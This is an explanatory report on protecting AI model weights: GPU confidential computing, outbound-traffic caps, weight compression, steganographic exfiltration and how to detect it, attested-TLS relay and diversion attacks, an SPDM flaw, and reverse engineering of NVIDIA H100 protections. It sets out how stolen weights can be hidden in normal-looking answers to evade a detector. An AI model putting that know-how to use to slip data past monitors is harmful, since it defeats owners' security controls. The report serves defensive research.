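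OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers. It reports two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of comparison Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, argues in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the format also needs independent implementations.

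Even a flawless implementation would accept reports forged with an attestation key stolen from a chip, as Pogorelec points out.

### Which chips can do this

The strongest version of these designs needs an accelerator with its own TEE. At the start of 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators used by American frontier developers that had one, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer based mainly on public documentation.

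| Accelerator | Protection documented in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | A TEE on the GPU, with its own attestation |
| AMD Instinct | No TEE on the GPU; an encrypted, authenticated link can join it to a confidential virtual machine |
| Google TPU v7 | Secure boot and a hardware root of trust; TEEs only on the main processor |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by AWS's Nitro platform and attestation before decryption; no equivalent of NVIDIA's on-chip protection |

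One weakness of the fallback described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is that the weights cross the bus in readable form. AMD's encrypted link fixes this, but security still depends on the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), and researchers have attacked AMD's.

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and said that more demand might put it on the roadmap. Google DeepMind's safety framework had listed TPUs with confidential computing under its highest security level in May 2024. The gap also matters for Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on TPUs, Trainium, Inferentia and NVIDIA GPUs. A developer that uses several kinds of chips can keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, but elsiejang1 notes that this becomes harder to maintain as the mix of chips grows.

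### Limits on outbound traffic

A cap on outgoing data works with any chip. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that model weights are much larger than most secrets. Under such a cap, a server might be able to send customers all their answers but not send out the weights in any reasonable time.

If outbound data is capped at 1 GB a day, an attacker who controls every server but cannot reach the equipment enforcing the cap would need about 1,000 days to copy out 1 TB of weights.

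In *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced "preliminary" caps on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block a transfer when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expects the caps to eventually be low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much else. The announcement gives no figure for the caps.

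A cap of 1 GB a day is probably unrealistic for a popular service, because the cap must allow the traffic that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model, so a cap at that level would delay an attacker by only one day. However, the paper mistakenly counts a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at two bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. Correcting this raises the traffic to about 4 TB a day and cuts the delay to about six hours.

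One reader of the post objected that a theft at full speed would leave customers without answers, which somebody would surely notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity.

The owner can lower the cap by compressing answers before they leave the protected servers. A compression program can use a language model's predictions to encode likely words in very few bits. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used this method to shrink chatbot answers to 18% of their original size, and to 9% with small add-ons trained on particular subjects. They estimate that this stretches one day to five, or to ten with the add-ons. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly gives about 20 days, although they measured that on mathematics and coding problems, not ordinary conversation.

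### A thief can compress too

Developers who compress a model to run it more cheaply need the compressed version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* by grouping similar sets of weights, storing one representative for each group, and then retraining the result.

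Brown and colleagues shrank Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, but it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The researchers also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based this figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not retrain and test the model, so it remains unconfirmed.

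The table applies these results to the illustrative model, with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each and a cap of 1 GB a day. In the last column, the owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data inside normal-looking answers. Brown and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the text can carry hidden data.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Days using the full cap | Days hidden in answers |
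|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 144 | 1,440 |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 12.5 | 125 |

A thief outside the company may not see every answer, only those sent to accounts the thief controls. Brown and colleagues include this in a formula for the number of days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of output that can carry hidden data. If the model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and 200,000 fake accounts each receive ten pages of text a day, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the thief shrinks the weights 32 times. If the owner has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, this compression raises the thief's chance of finishing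 from 0.2% to 83%.

Images help the thief even more, cutting the 188 days to less than four at one image per account per day. This result depends heavily on the fixed 0.1%, since a busier thief would presumably be easier to notice.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly scrambling the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, failed partly because a thief can undo much of the scrambling mathematically. Hiding an identifying mark in the weights can help trace a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it survived light retraining, but the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

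### Detecting weights hidden in answers

A compromised server can hide data in ordinary prose. Where two words fit about equally well, it picks the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The text reads normally, so a filter for strange output will miss it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the server's choice of tokens. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one using numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A second, trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed can calculate which token the first server should have picked. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing time than generating it.

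The two servers sometimes disagree even when both are honest, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. These differences can change the choice between two close candidate tokens. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out differently. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only at those points. If the checker would accept k different tokens at one position, the thief can send at most log₂ k bits there.

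On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, this reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief first compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, it would take about 29 days. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because it is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions.

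For the limit to hold, the checking server must also be honest, the logs must be tamper-proof, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers will be checked or leak data through side channels such as timing.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should set off an alarm, and this is difficult to decide. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found mismatches in only 0.4 to 1.75% of honest tokens, but 41 to 87% of whole honest answers contained at least one. When they turned the 2025 rule into a simple alarm, it missed a basic attack completely and went off for nearly all honest traffic.

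Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the checker multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the checker sets before seeing the answer. With an honest server the factor averages no more than 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A standard theorem then says that the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring runs. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

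If the thief's program did not know the seed, this method caught it in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A program that knows the seed can restrict itself to the closest choices, where honest mismatches are common. The method still caught such a program on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used for the 200-day figure, the method never caught the program within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

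Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that leaks this slow can delay the theft of a whole model but not of a small secret. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit decryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the average length in their test. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage would need only that key, so a cap on outgoing traffic has to cover the storage as well as the servers that run the model.

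## Machine-checked analysis of the protocols that carry attestation

An attestation report is only useful if the party that checks it then sends its secrets to the machine the report describes. The protocol that carries the report has to guarantee this. Two such protocols matter for AI models. Attested TLS connects a client to a TEE over a network, and SPDM lets a processor authenticate a device such as a GPU. Researchers have used automatic provers to find serious flaws in both.

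In the key release sequence described earlier, the client is the owner's key server and the secret is the key to the weights. When someone uses a private AI service, the client is their phone or computer and the secret is the prompt.

### How a symbolic prover works

A researcher gives the prover a model of the protocol and a property that should hold. The model represents keys and ciphertexts as symbols, such as enc(m, k) for a message m encrypted with a key k. Under one rule, anyone holding both enc(m, k) and k can obtain m. No other rule recovers m from the ciphertext, so encryption in the model is perfect. The model uses the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network and can apply the rules to whatever he has collected.

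Most machine-checked analyses of attestation use the provers ProVerif or Tamarin. ProVerif translates a model of the protocol into implications of the form "if the attacker has A and B, he can get C" and works out what follows from them. In Tamarin, each protocol step is a rule that replaces some facts about the current state with others. For example, a rule might replace "the server has received nonce n" with "the server has sent a signed report containing n". *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting a client's application, uses Tamarin to model a security chip's signatures and the hashes of the application's code.

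Tamarin works backwards from a violation of the property through the steps that could have led to it. If every route ends in a contradiction, Tamarin has proved the property for any number of simultaneous runs, which Lowe had to do by hand. If a route has no contradiction, Tamarin prints it as an attack trace, a list of steps that a researcher can try on real software. No program can settle every question of this kind, so either tool may run indefinitely, and ProVerif sometimes reports that it can't decide.

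Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, wrote the central property for attested TLS like this:

ClientX(ev, x) ∧ ServerX(ev, y) → x = y

This property requires that if a client accepted the report ev in a session with secret x, and a server produced ev in a session with secret y, then x and y are the same. An attack trace is a run in which the client accepts a genuine report but shares its session secret with someone other than the server that produced the report.

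The prover's answer depends on what the researcher put into the model. The researcher has to specify, for example, that raising gˣ to the power y gives the same result as raising gʸ to the power x. Otherwise, two honest parties in the model would never agree on a key. Similarly, an attacker in the model can steal a private key only if the researcher adds a rule that allows it. Much of the argument about attested TLS is about whether one such rule is reasonable.

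### Attestation before, during or after the handshake

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led most of the formal work on these protocols. Sardar's *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (2026) sorts the designs by when the chip signs its report.

| When the chip signs | What has to change below the application | Attacks found by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the TLS handshake | How certificates are issued | Replay, diversion |
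| During the handshake | The TLS protocol | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None known |

An attestation report signed before the handshake can be old, so an attacker may be able to replay it. Signing the report during the handshake lets the client supply a nonce. Signing it afterwards requires an extra exchange of messages, and the client has to hold back its secrets until it has checked the report.

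The same project used to prefer attestation during the handshake. In *Attested TLS and Formalization*, a conference abstract listing partners such as Arm, Huawei and Siemens, Sardar (2024) said that this approach offered high security and low latency, while attestation after the handshake was slow. The formal analysis was still under way, and it later convinced him of the opposite. His present view is more credible because he gave up a design that he and his partners had been promoting. His change of view is also a good reason to be careful with "none known" in the table. In February 2025, he told the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) TLS working group that an early proposal for attestation after the handshake also looked vulnerable, though nobody had yet analysed it formally.

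### Diversion: the right software on the wrong machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal called TLS-a, two protocols that send an attestation report in place of the server's usual TLS certificate. The client can check what software the server runs, but can no longer check whose server it is.

Suppose Alice wants to send medical records to a model that Bob's company runs in a TEE. Mallory controls the network. She also owns a server with a suitable chip and has extracted the chip's attestation key.

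1. Alice opens a connection to Bob's server and sends a nonce. Mallory redirects the connection to her own server.
2. Mallory writes a report containing the measurement of Bob's software, Alice's nonce and Mallory's own public key. She signs it with the extracted attestation key.
3. Alice checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is hers and that the measurement is the one she expects. Everything matches.
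4. Alice encrypts the records for Mallory's server, and Mallory reads them.

Mallory can carry out this attack without touching Bob's server, using one compromised machine anywhere in the world. The attack works until the chip maker revokes that machine's certificate, and Mallory has no reason to report the compromise.

A milder version needs no stolen key. Mallory can redirect Alice to another honest machine that runs the same software. The software will treat the records the same way there, but Alice doesn't know who operates that machine or who has physical access to it. Sardar gives the example of a customer who wants to reach a particular bank but learns only that some machine has the expected software.

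Sardar's remedy is to require an ordinary web certificate as well as the attestation report, so that an attacker has to break Bob's own machine rather than just any machine. The server signs the TLS handshake only once, which proves that it holds one private key, but the combined scheme needs proof of two. The scheme also needs a way to give a confidential virtual machine a lasting identity and get the matching private key into it safely. Sardar left both problems open.

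A key server that releases weights to any genuine chip with the right measurement has the same problem. The weight owner can avoid it by accepting only chips on a known list, as Birkholz and colleagues advise.

### Relay: a genuine report in somebody else's session

In a relay attack, Mallory uses a genuine report from Bob's machine in her own session, much as Lowe's intruder forwarded a reply that he could not have written himself.

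The attack is easiest when the report contains only the random number from Alice's opening TLS message:

1. Alice opens a connection to Bob's server, and Mallory intercepts it.
2. Mallory opens a separate connection to Bob's server and copies Alice's random number into it.
3. Bob's chip signs a report containing that number.
4. Mallory passes the report to Alice, in a session whose keys Mallory knows.
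5. Alice accepts the report and sends her data. Mallory reads it, and can send it on to Bob's server so that Alice gets a normal answer.

If Alice also checks a web certificate, Mallory needs a working credential for Bob's service too, but she does not need to extract anything from the TEE.

Most of the affected products put the server's public key into the report, which makes the attack much harder. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, is the best documented of them. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe its protocol in *TLS and TEEs*. The client picks a 64-byte nonce, the server generates a new key pair for every connection, and the chip signs a report containing SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). The client recomputes the hash from the key in the server's certificate.

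Mallory can still obtain a genuine report, but she now also has to sign her handshake with Alice using Bob's private key. The relay therefore works only if that key leaks from the TEE, in which case the report gives Alice no further protection.

### Seven bindings, all insecure

An attestation report has a field that the server can fill with data of its choice, and the chip signs this field along with the rest of the report. In a paper accepted for the ESORICS conference, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif to check seven ways of filling the field and found all of them insecure. The products in the table come from the September 2026 version of the Internet-Draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), except for Meta's original design, which comes from the earlier slides.

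| Data in the report | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS message | Meta's original design |
| Separate attestation nonce from the client | – |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; a test implementation adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium; Meta's updated specification |
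| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier IETF draft |

Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, based on which secret the report is tied to. Level 1 ties it to the shared Diffie-Hellman secret gˣʸ. Level 2 ties it to the client's handshake key, which depends on both opening messages and encrypts the client's Finished message. Level 3 ties it to the client's application key, which encrypts the data the client wants to protect, such as a decryption key for weights. Reaching one level implies reaching those below it. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, none of the implementations in the analysis reached even level 1.

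On this analysis, attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at most. The application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished. The server sends its report before that, when the key doesn't exist yet, so the report can't contain it.

The proposed fix achieves this by changing the server's handshake signature, the CertificateVerify message, so that it ties the attestation report to the handshake messages exchanged so far. For level 3, the recommendation is to move attestation to after the handshake, when both sides have the application key.

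### How serious is the flaw?

*CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the flaw in Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker needs local access and must first extract the server's temporary private key through physical access to the hardware, a side channel or an attack on the processor's speculative execution. The entry rates the attack as highly complex and records no known exploitation. There was no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026, but a later listing, *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), marks only versions before 0.9.0 as affected, which suggests that version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw.

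Cocos AI's developers accept the finding but point out how much the attack requires. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. Each connection has its own key, so an attacker would also have to extract it during the handshake. An attacker who can read keys from the TEE's memory that quickly can perhaps read the client's data there too, without using a relay.

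That reply is strong for Cocos AI's design but weaker elsewhere. If a server keeps the same signing key for weeks, an attacker has much more time to obtain it, and a single brief leak exposes every later connection. Keys can also leak without an attack on the chip, and the Internet-Draft mentions defective software, keys supplied from outside the TEE and poor random numbers as possible causes. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although Sardar and colleagues don't claim that this compromised any attested TLS product. Cocos AI's developers conclude that they should not rely entirely on one assumption, and they planned to adopt the level 2 fix.

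The reply does not apply to a design that puts only a nonce in the report, because there the attacker needs no leaked key. Meta's original design for Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026), was of this kind. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed it without formal methods and did not find the relay attack. By September 2026 the Internet-Draft listed an updated Meta specification that includes the server's public key. By the reasoning above, this should make a relay much harder, because an attacker now needs the private key. Sardar and colleagues still counted both Meta's design and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as vulnerable.

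In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) rightly argues that headlines about broken confidential computing went too far, because the researchers broke one way of building a connection, not the chips or attestation itself. He recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and using that secret to authenticate later connections. His company, Anjuna, sells a product built this way. But the secret still has to reach the right TEE over a channel tied to the attestation report, just as a TLS session must be. If the secret later leaks, an attacker can use it to impersonate the TEE.

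The Internet-Draft is an individual submission and a work in progress, and it reads as advocacy. It lists 14 published advisories, which sounds worse than it is, because three describe the original Cocos AI flaw and seven come from one company, Privasys. Two of the three rated "critical" also have little to do with the timing problem. In one, Contrast's generated policies did not detect a swapped software image. In the other, a version of Cocos AI could accept a report whose data field was empty. Both are bugs in the software that checks reports, and a proof about the protocol would not have prevented them.

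The draft also compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is poor evidence for this, because it has no scores for several well-known physical attacks and vendors commonly exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Some of those attacks could leak the key that a relay needs.

### What the standards group did

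The IETF's working group on this problem is SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). According to Sardar, it is the first IETF group whose charter requires formal analysis. The main proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn on 23 July 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable test implementation was archived. In September, Privasys changed two of its software libraries to perform attestation after the handshake.

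A newer SEAT proposal still attests during the handshake, but adds a stage afterwards for repeating the attestation. Sardar and colleagues say the later stage may stop relays but makes the earlier one pointless. A competing proposal attests only after the handshake. Both were still drafts in September 2026, so a developer who already needs attested TLS has to choose a design without a finished standard.

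### TLSLatch: attesting the key share

Two designs from September 2026 try to fix the problem without waiting for changes to TLS. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, begin by working out what an attacker needs to sit between a client and a genuine server. They find two sufficient combinations:

T ∧ R, or T ∧ B

T is the ability to pass the client's identity check. R is access to a live TEE that the client's policy accepts and from which the attacker can obtain the data. B is a copy of the secret that lets the attested server read its traffic. In RA-TLS with self-signed certificates, anyone can meet condition T, and the diversion attack exploits this missing identity. In some other designs, one private key provides both T and B, so an attacker who steals it needs nothing else.

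Their system, TLSLatch, separates the two:

1. The client sends its opening TLS message. A small program on the client's machine, the gate, lets this through and holds back everything after it.
2. The server answers with its key share, Y = gʸ. A second program inside the confidential virtual machine sees Y leave, hashes it, and has the chip sign a report containing the hash.
3. The client hashes the key share that it received and compares the result with the report. Meanwhile its TLS library checks the server's certificate as usual.
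4. If the report is good, the gate releases the waiting packets. If not, it drops them.

Suppose Mallory has stolen the private key for Bob's certificate. If she sends Alice a key share of her own, no genuine report will match it. If she forwards Bob's key share, the report will match, but she doesn't know y, the secret value behind that share, so she can't compute the session keys. A stolen y would expose only one connection.

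The design needs no changes to applications or TLS libraries. Requests of 1 KB finished 57 to 66% sooner than with a system that wraps one TLS connection inside another. The prototype's server ran on a Hygon processor, which has its own kind of confidential virtual machine, so the figures may not apply to Intel or AMD processors.

Gu and colleagues prove their security claim by hand. They assume that y never leaves the TEE and that the program watching for key shares reports only real ones. The proof doesn't cover resumed sessions or data that a client sends before the handshake finishes. In their Internet-Draft, Sardar and colleagues maintain that a binding must include a shared secret to stop relays, but TLSLatch uses only the public value Y, and this disagreement is unresolved. Gu and colleagues' argument that Y is enough looks sound on its own assumptions, but given the history of this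 field, it would be worth checking in ProVerif or Tamarin.

### TEE Anchor: attesting the owner

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) addresses diversion instead. Each processor has a unique chip ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificates. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for this ID. A client checks the report as usual, then checks that the chip ID in the evidence matches the organisation's certificate.

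Mallory's server now fails the check because Bob's company never signed a certificate for the server's chip. It fails even if she has extracted the chip's attestation key, since the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip's ID. Bob's company can also revoke a certificate when it sells or loses a machine, without waiting for the chip maker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The company's certificates amount to a signed version of the list of known chips that a well-run key server would keep anyway.

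Sakurai's argument for ruling out relay attacks is weaker. He argues that a relay needs a leaked private key, that such a leak requires a physical attack, and that a trustworthy organisation prevents physical attacks on its own premises. He sets aside bugs in the workload and unknown flaws in the chip, both of which can leak keys without anyone entering the building. The certificate also doesn't protect against a technician who works for the organisation, so the owner of model weights must again trust the cloud provider's staff.

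### SPDM: an attack between two modes

Before weights reach a GPU, the processor has to verify that the GPU is genuine. It does this using SPDM, which the two devices also use to agree on the keys for their connection. Much of SPDM's design comes from TLS 1.3. The DMTF, an industry standards body whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, publishes SPDM.

*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) is the first formal analysis of SPDM. It models three modes of version 1.2.1 separately in Tamarin and analyses the main security properties of each. The modes include one in which the devices identify themselves with certificates and agree on a new key, and one in which they rely on a key that both already hold.

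Separate models can't reveal an attack that mixes two modes. For *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025), the same researchers modelled the whole of SPDM 1.2 together, including switches between modes, and Tamarin found such an attack. It completely breaks authentication in the mode with a pre-shared key:

1. The attacker starts a session in the certificate mode and agrees a new secret with the device. This step does not require the pre-shared key.
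2. The attacker then sends the closing message of the pre-shared-key mode, computed from the new secret.
3. The device accepts the message and treats the attacker as someone who has proved knowledge of the pre-shared key.

Every message in this sequence was legitimate in its own mode, but the device failed to check that the beginning and end of the session belonged together.

The researchers carried out the attack on SPDM's reference implementation and reported it to the DMTF, which registered it with a severity of 9 out of 10. Their fix went into both the reference implementation and the standard. They then used Tamarin to prove that the repaired protocol as a whole is secure, including against attacks that cross between modes. This result is much stronger than those of the separate analyses, and the outcome is better than attested TLS has reached so far.

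The attack may matter less for GPUs than its score suggests. It works only on devices that support both modes, and it deceives the device about who is connecting to it. An owner of weights worries more about the reverse case, where a processor sends weights to a fake GPU. The proof covers the protocol in the standard, so it does not rule out mistakes in a manufacturer's firmware or in how the manufacturer uses the keys SPDM produces.

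### Sound keys and sound cryptography

All these proofs assume that only the chip can sign a valid report. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a memory interposer to forge reports on Intel TDX, and no protocol can distinguish such a report from a real one.

The proofs also treat the cryptography as unbreakable. Developers are replacing Diffie-Hellman with ML-KEM, a lattice-based way of agreeing keys that should resist quantum computers. In May 2026, Nathanael Ritz, who works on proposals for SEAT, rebuilt the ProVerif model of the Cocos AI flaw with ML-KEM and found that the relay still worked. Switching to ML-KEM does not supply the missing link between a report and a session. His model also assumes that ML-KEM itself is secure, so it can't be used to test that.

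In the mailing-list discussion that included his results, Yaakov Stein proposed checking TLS under four assumptions about which cryptography fails. For instance, if a large quantum computer breaks elliptic curves but ML-KEM holds, connections that use ML-KEM alone should stay secure. If someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer while elliptic curves still hold, only connections that combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange should stay secure.

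Intel and AMD currently sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who found a practical way to forge these signatures could produce valid reports for any chip, without owning one or opening a server. A large quantum computer would break elliptic-curve signatures, so NIST, the American standards agency, advises moving to post-quantum ones.

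## What reverse engineering shows about NVIDIA's GPU protection

A sound protocol can deliver weights safely to a GPU, but their protection there depends on NVIDIA's hardware and firmware. NVIDIA has published little about how either works, so researchers have had to reverse engineer the design.

A Hopper GPU holds model weights unencrypted in its memory, protected only by access controls. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising the layout of weights in GPU memory, explains that the GPU fetches the weights every time it runs the model, and that encrypting the memory would slow down every fetch too much. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU's processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection between them. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack.

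PCIe, the bus between the main processor and the GPU, is much more exposed, as the earlier bus analyser example showed. Whoever runs the host can also try to load different firmware onto the GPU or reassign the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

### How outsiders studied a closed product

The most detailed outside study comes from IBM Research and Ohio State University. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is an early version. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) is the final one, presented at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. The researchers examined an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, attached to an AMD SEV-SNP server.

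NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, which an operating system uses to control the GPU. It does not publish the source code of the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, the software AI programs use to run calculations on the GPU. The team added logging to the open drivers to record the messages between the drivers and the GPU, then decoded them using 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's development kit. CUDA encrypts data by calling the open-source library OpenSSL, which the team replaced with a version that logged every call. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile cloud operator would.

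For parts they couldn't observe, they relied on NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts, and they labelled their guesses as guesses.

### Secure boot

Several small processors on the GPU run the protection. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Its permanent boot code checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip also checks it.

The driver then gives the FSP the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on this piece before starting it, and the piece then checks and loads the rest. Finally, the GSP starts SEC2, a processor that NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. This step happens entirely inside the GPU, so the researchers could only guess that the GSP checks a signature there too.

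Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign but allows an old signed version with a known bug, which is one reason the owner also needs attestation.

### The firewall

Normally the host can access the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and the GPU's memory. In protected mode, a firewall blocks most access to both. Around 90% of the GPU's memory can become a "compute protected region" that the host cannot reach. Once a computing unit on the GPU has used this region, the hardware stops that unit from using any memory outside it. A malicious program on the GPU therefore can't simply write the weights somewhere the host can read them. Bulk data leave the GPU through copy engines, which encrypt them.

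To test the register firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with protection off, then on.

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that return a value falls from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. That is strong evidence that the firewall works, but NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining 1,042 fields contain. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the remote-management paths that stay open give only anonymous information about the card's health. At least one register the host can read reveals more, because the driver uses it to track reports of memory faults, which come from the customer's workload.

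A zero in the scan could mean that the firewall hid a register or that no register exists at that address. The program only read registers, so it did not test whether the host can still change a setting by writing to one.

### Forty-four keys

The driver inside the confidential virtual machine uses SPDM to agree a master secret with the GSP. The two sides derive 44 keys from it:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP: commands, memory transfers and fault reports.
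- Six protect traffic to SEC2. User programs, the kernel and memory wiping each have one key for encryption and one for signing.
- Thirty-two belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has separate keys for each direction, and for user programs and the kernel.

Separating the keys limits the damage from a leak. For example, a CUDA program receives only the user keys, so an attacker who steals keys from the program still can't read the kernel's traffic.

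All the keys start out in the driver, so the protection doesn't keep out an administrator inside the virtual machine. That administrator may work for the cloud provider. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that whoever administers Kubernetes, a common system for running programs in the cloud, can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. Their design releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed attestation, and disables memory dumps in the guest system.

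### Attesting the GPU

The GPU has its own attestation procedure, separate from the main processor's. A program in the confidential virtual machine, the verifier, carries it out:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce and up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. It derived the signing key at startup from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its boot firmware.
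3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. Those for the attestation key and the device's identity come from the GPU, and the other three come from the driver. The verifier replaces the last of these, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
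5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements for this driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

NVIDIA issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the expected measurements for GPU attestation. Passing attestation therefore means that a genuine GPU is running firmware NVIDIA has approved, which may still contain flaws. Attackers with physical access have also passed attestation by using a report from another machine.

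Attestation protects only owners who use it. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver accepts no work until a "ready" setting is on, but a user can turn it on without attestation. In developer mode, the setting is on from the start. This mode still encrypts traffic, but it enables the GPU's performance counters, which NVIDIA otherwise disables because they could reveal what a program is doing. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, but an owner who skips that check may not notice the mode is on.

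### Six routes across the bus

Everything that crosses the bus goes through the shared-memory bounce buffers described earlier. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of traffic and rated each for confidentiality and integrity.

| Traffic | What the host can see or change | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands between driver and GSP | Queue positions, sequence numbers, message lengths | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk |
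| Small memory transfers between driver and GSP | Approximate size, from timing | Possible leak, low risk | No problem seen |
| Memory-fault reports | When a fault occurs | Possible leak, low risk | No problem seen |
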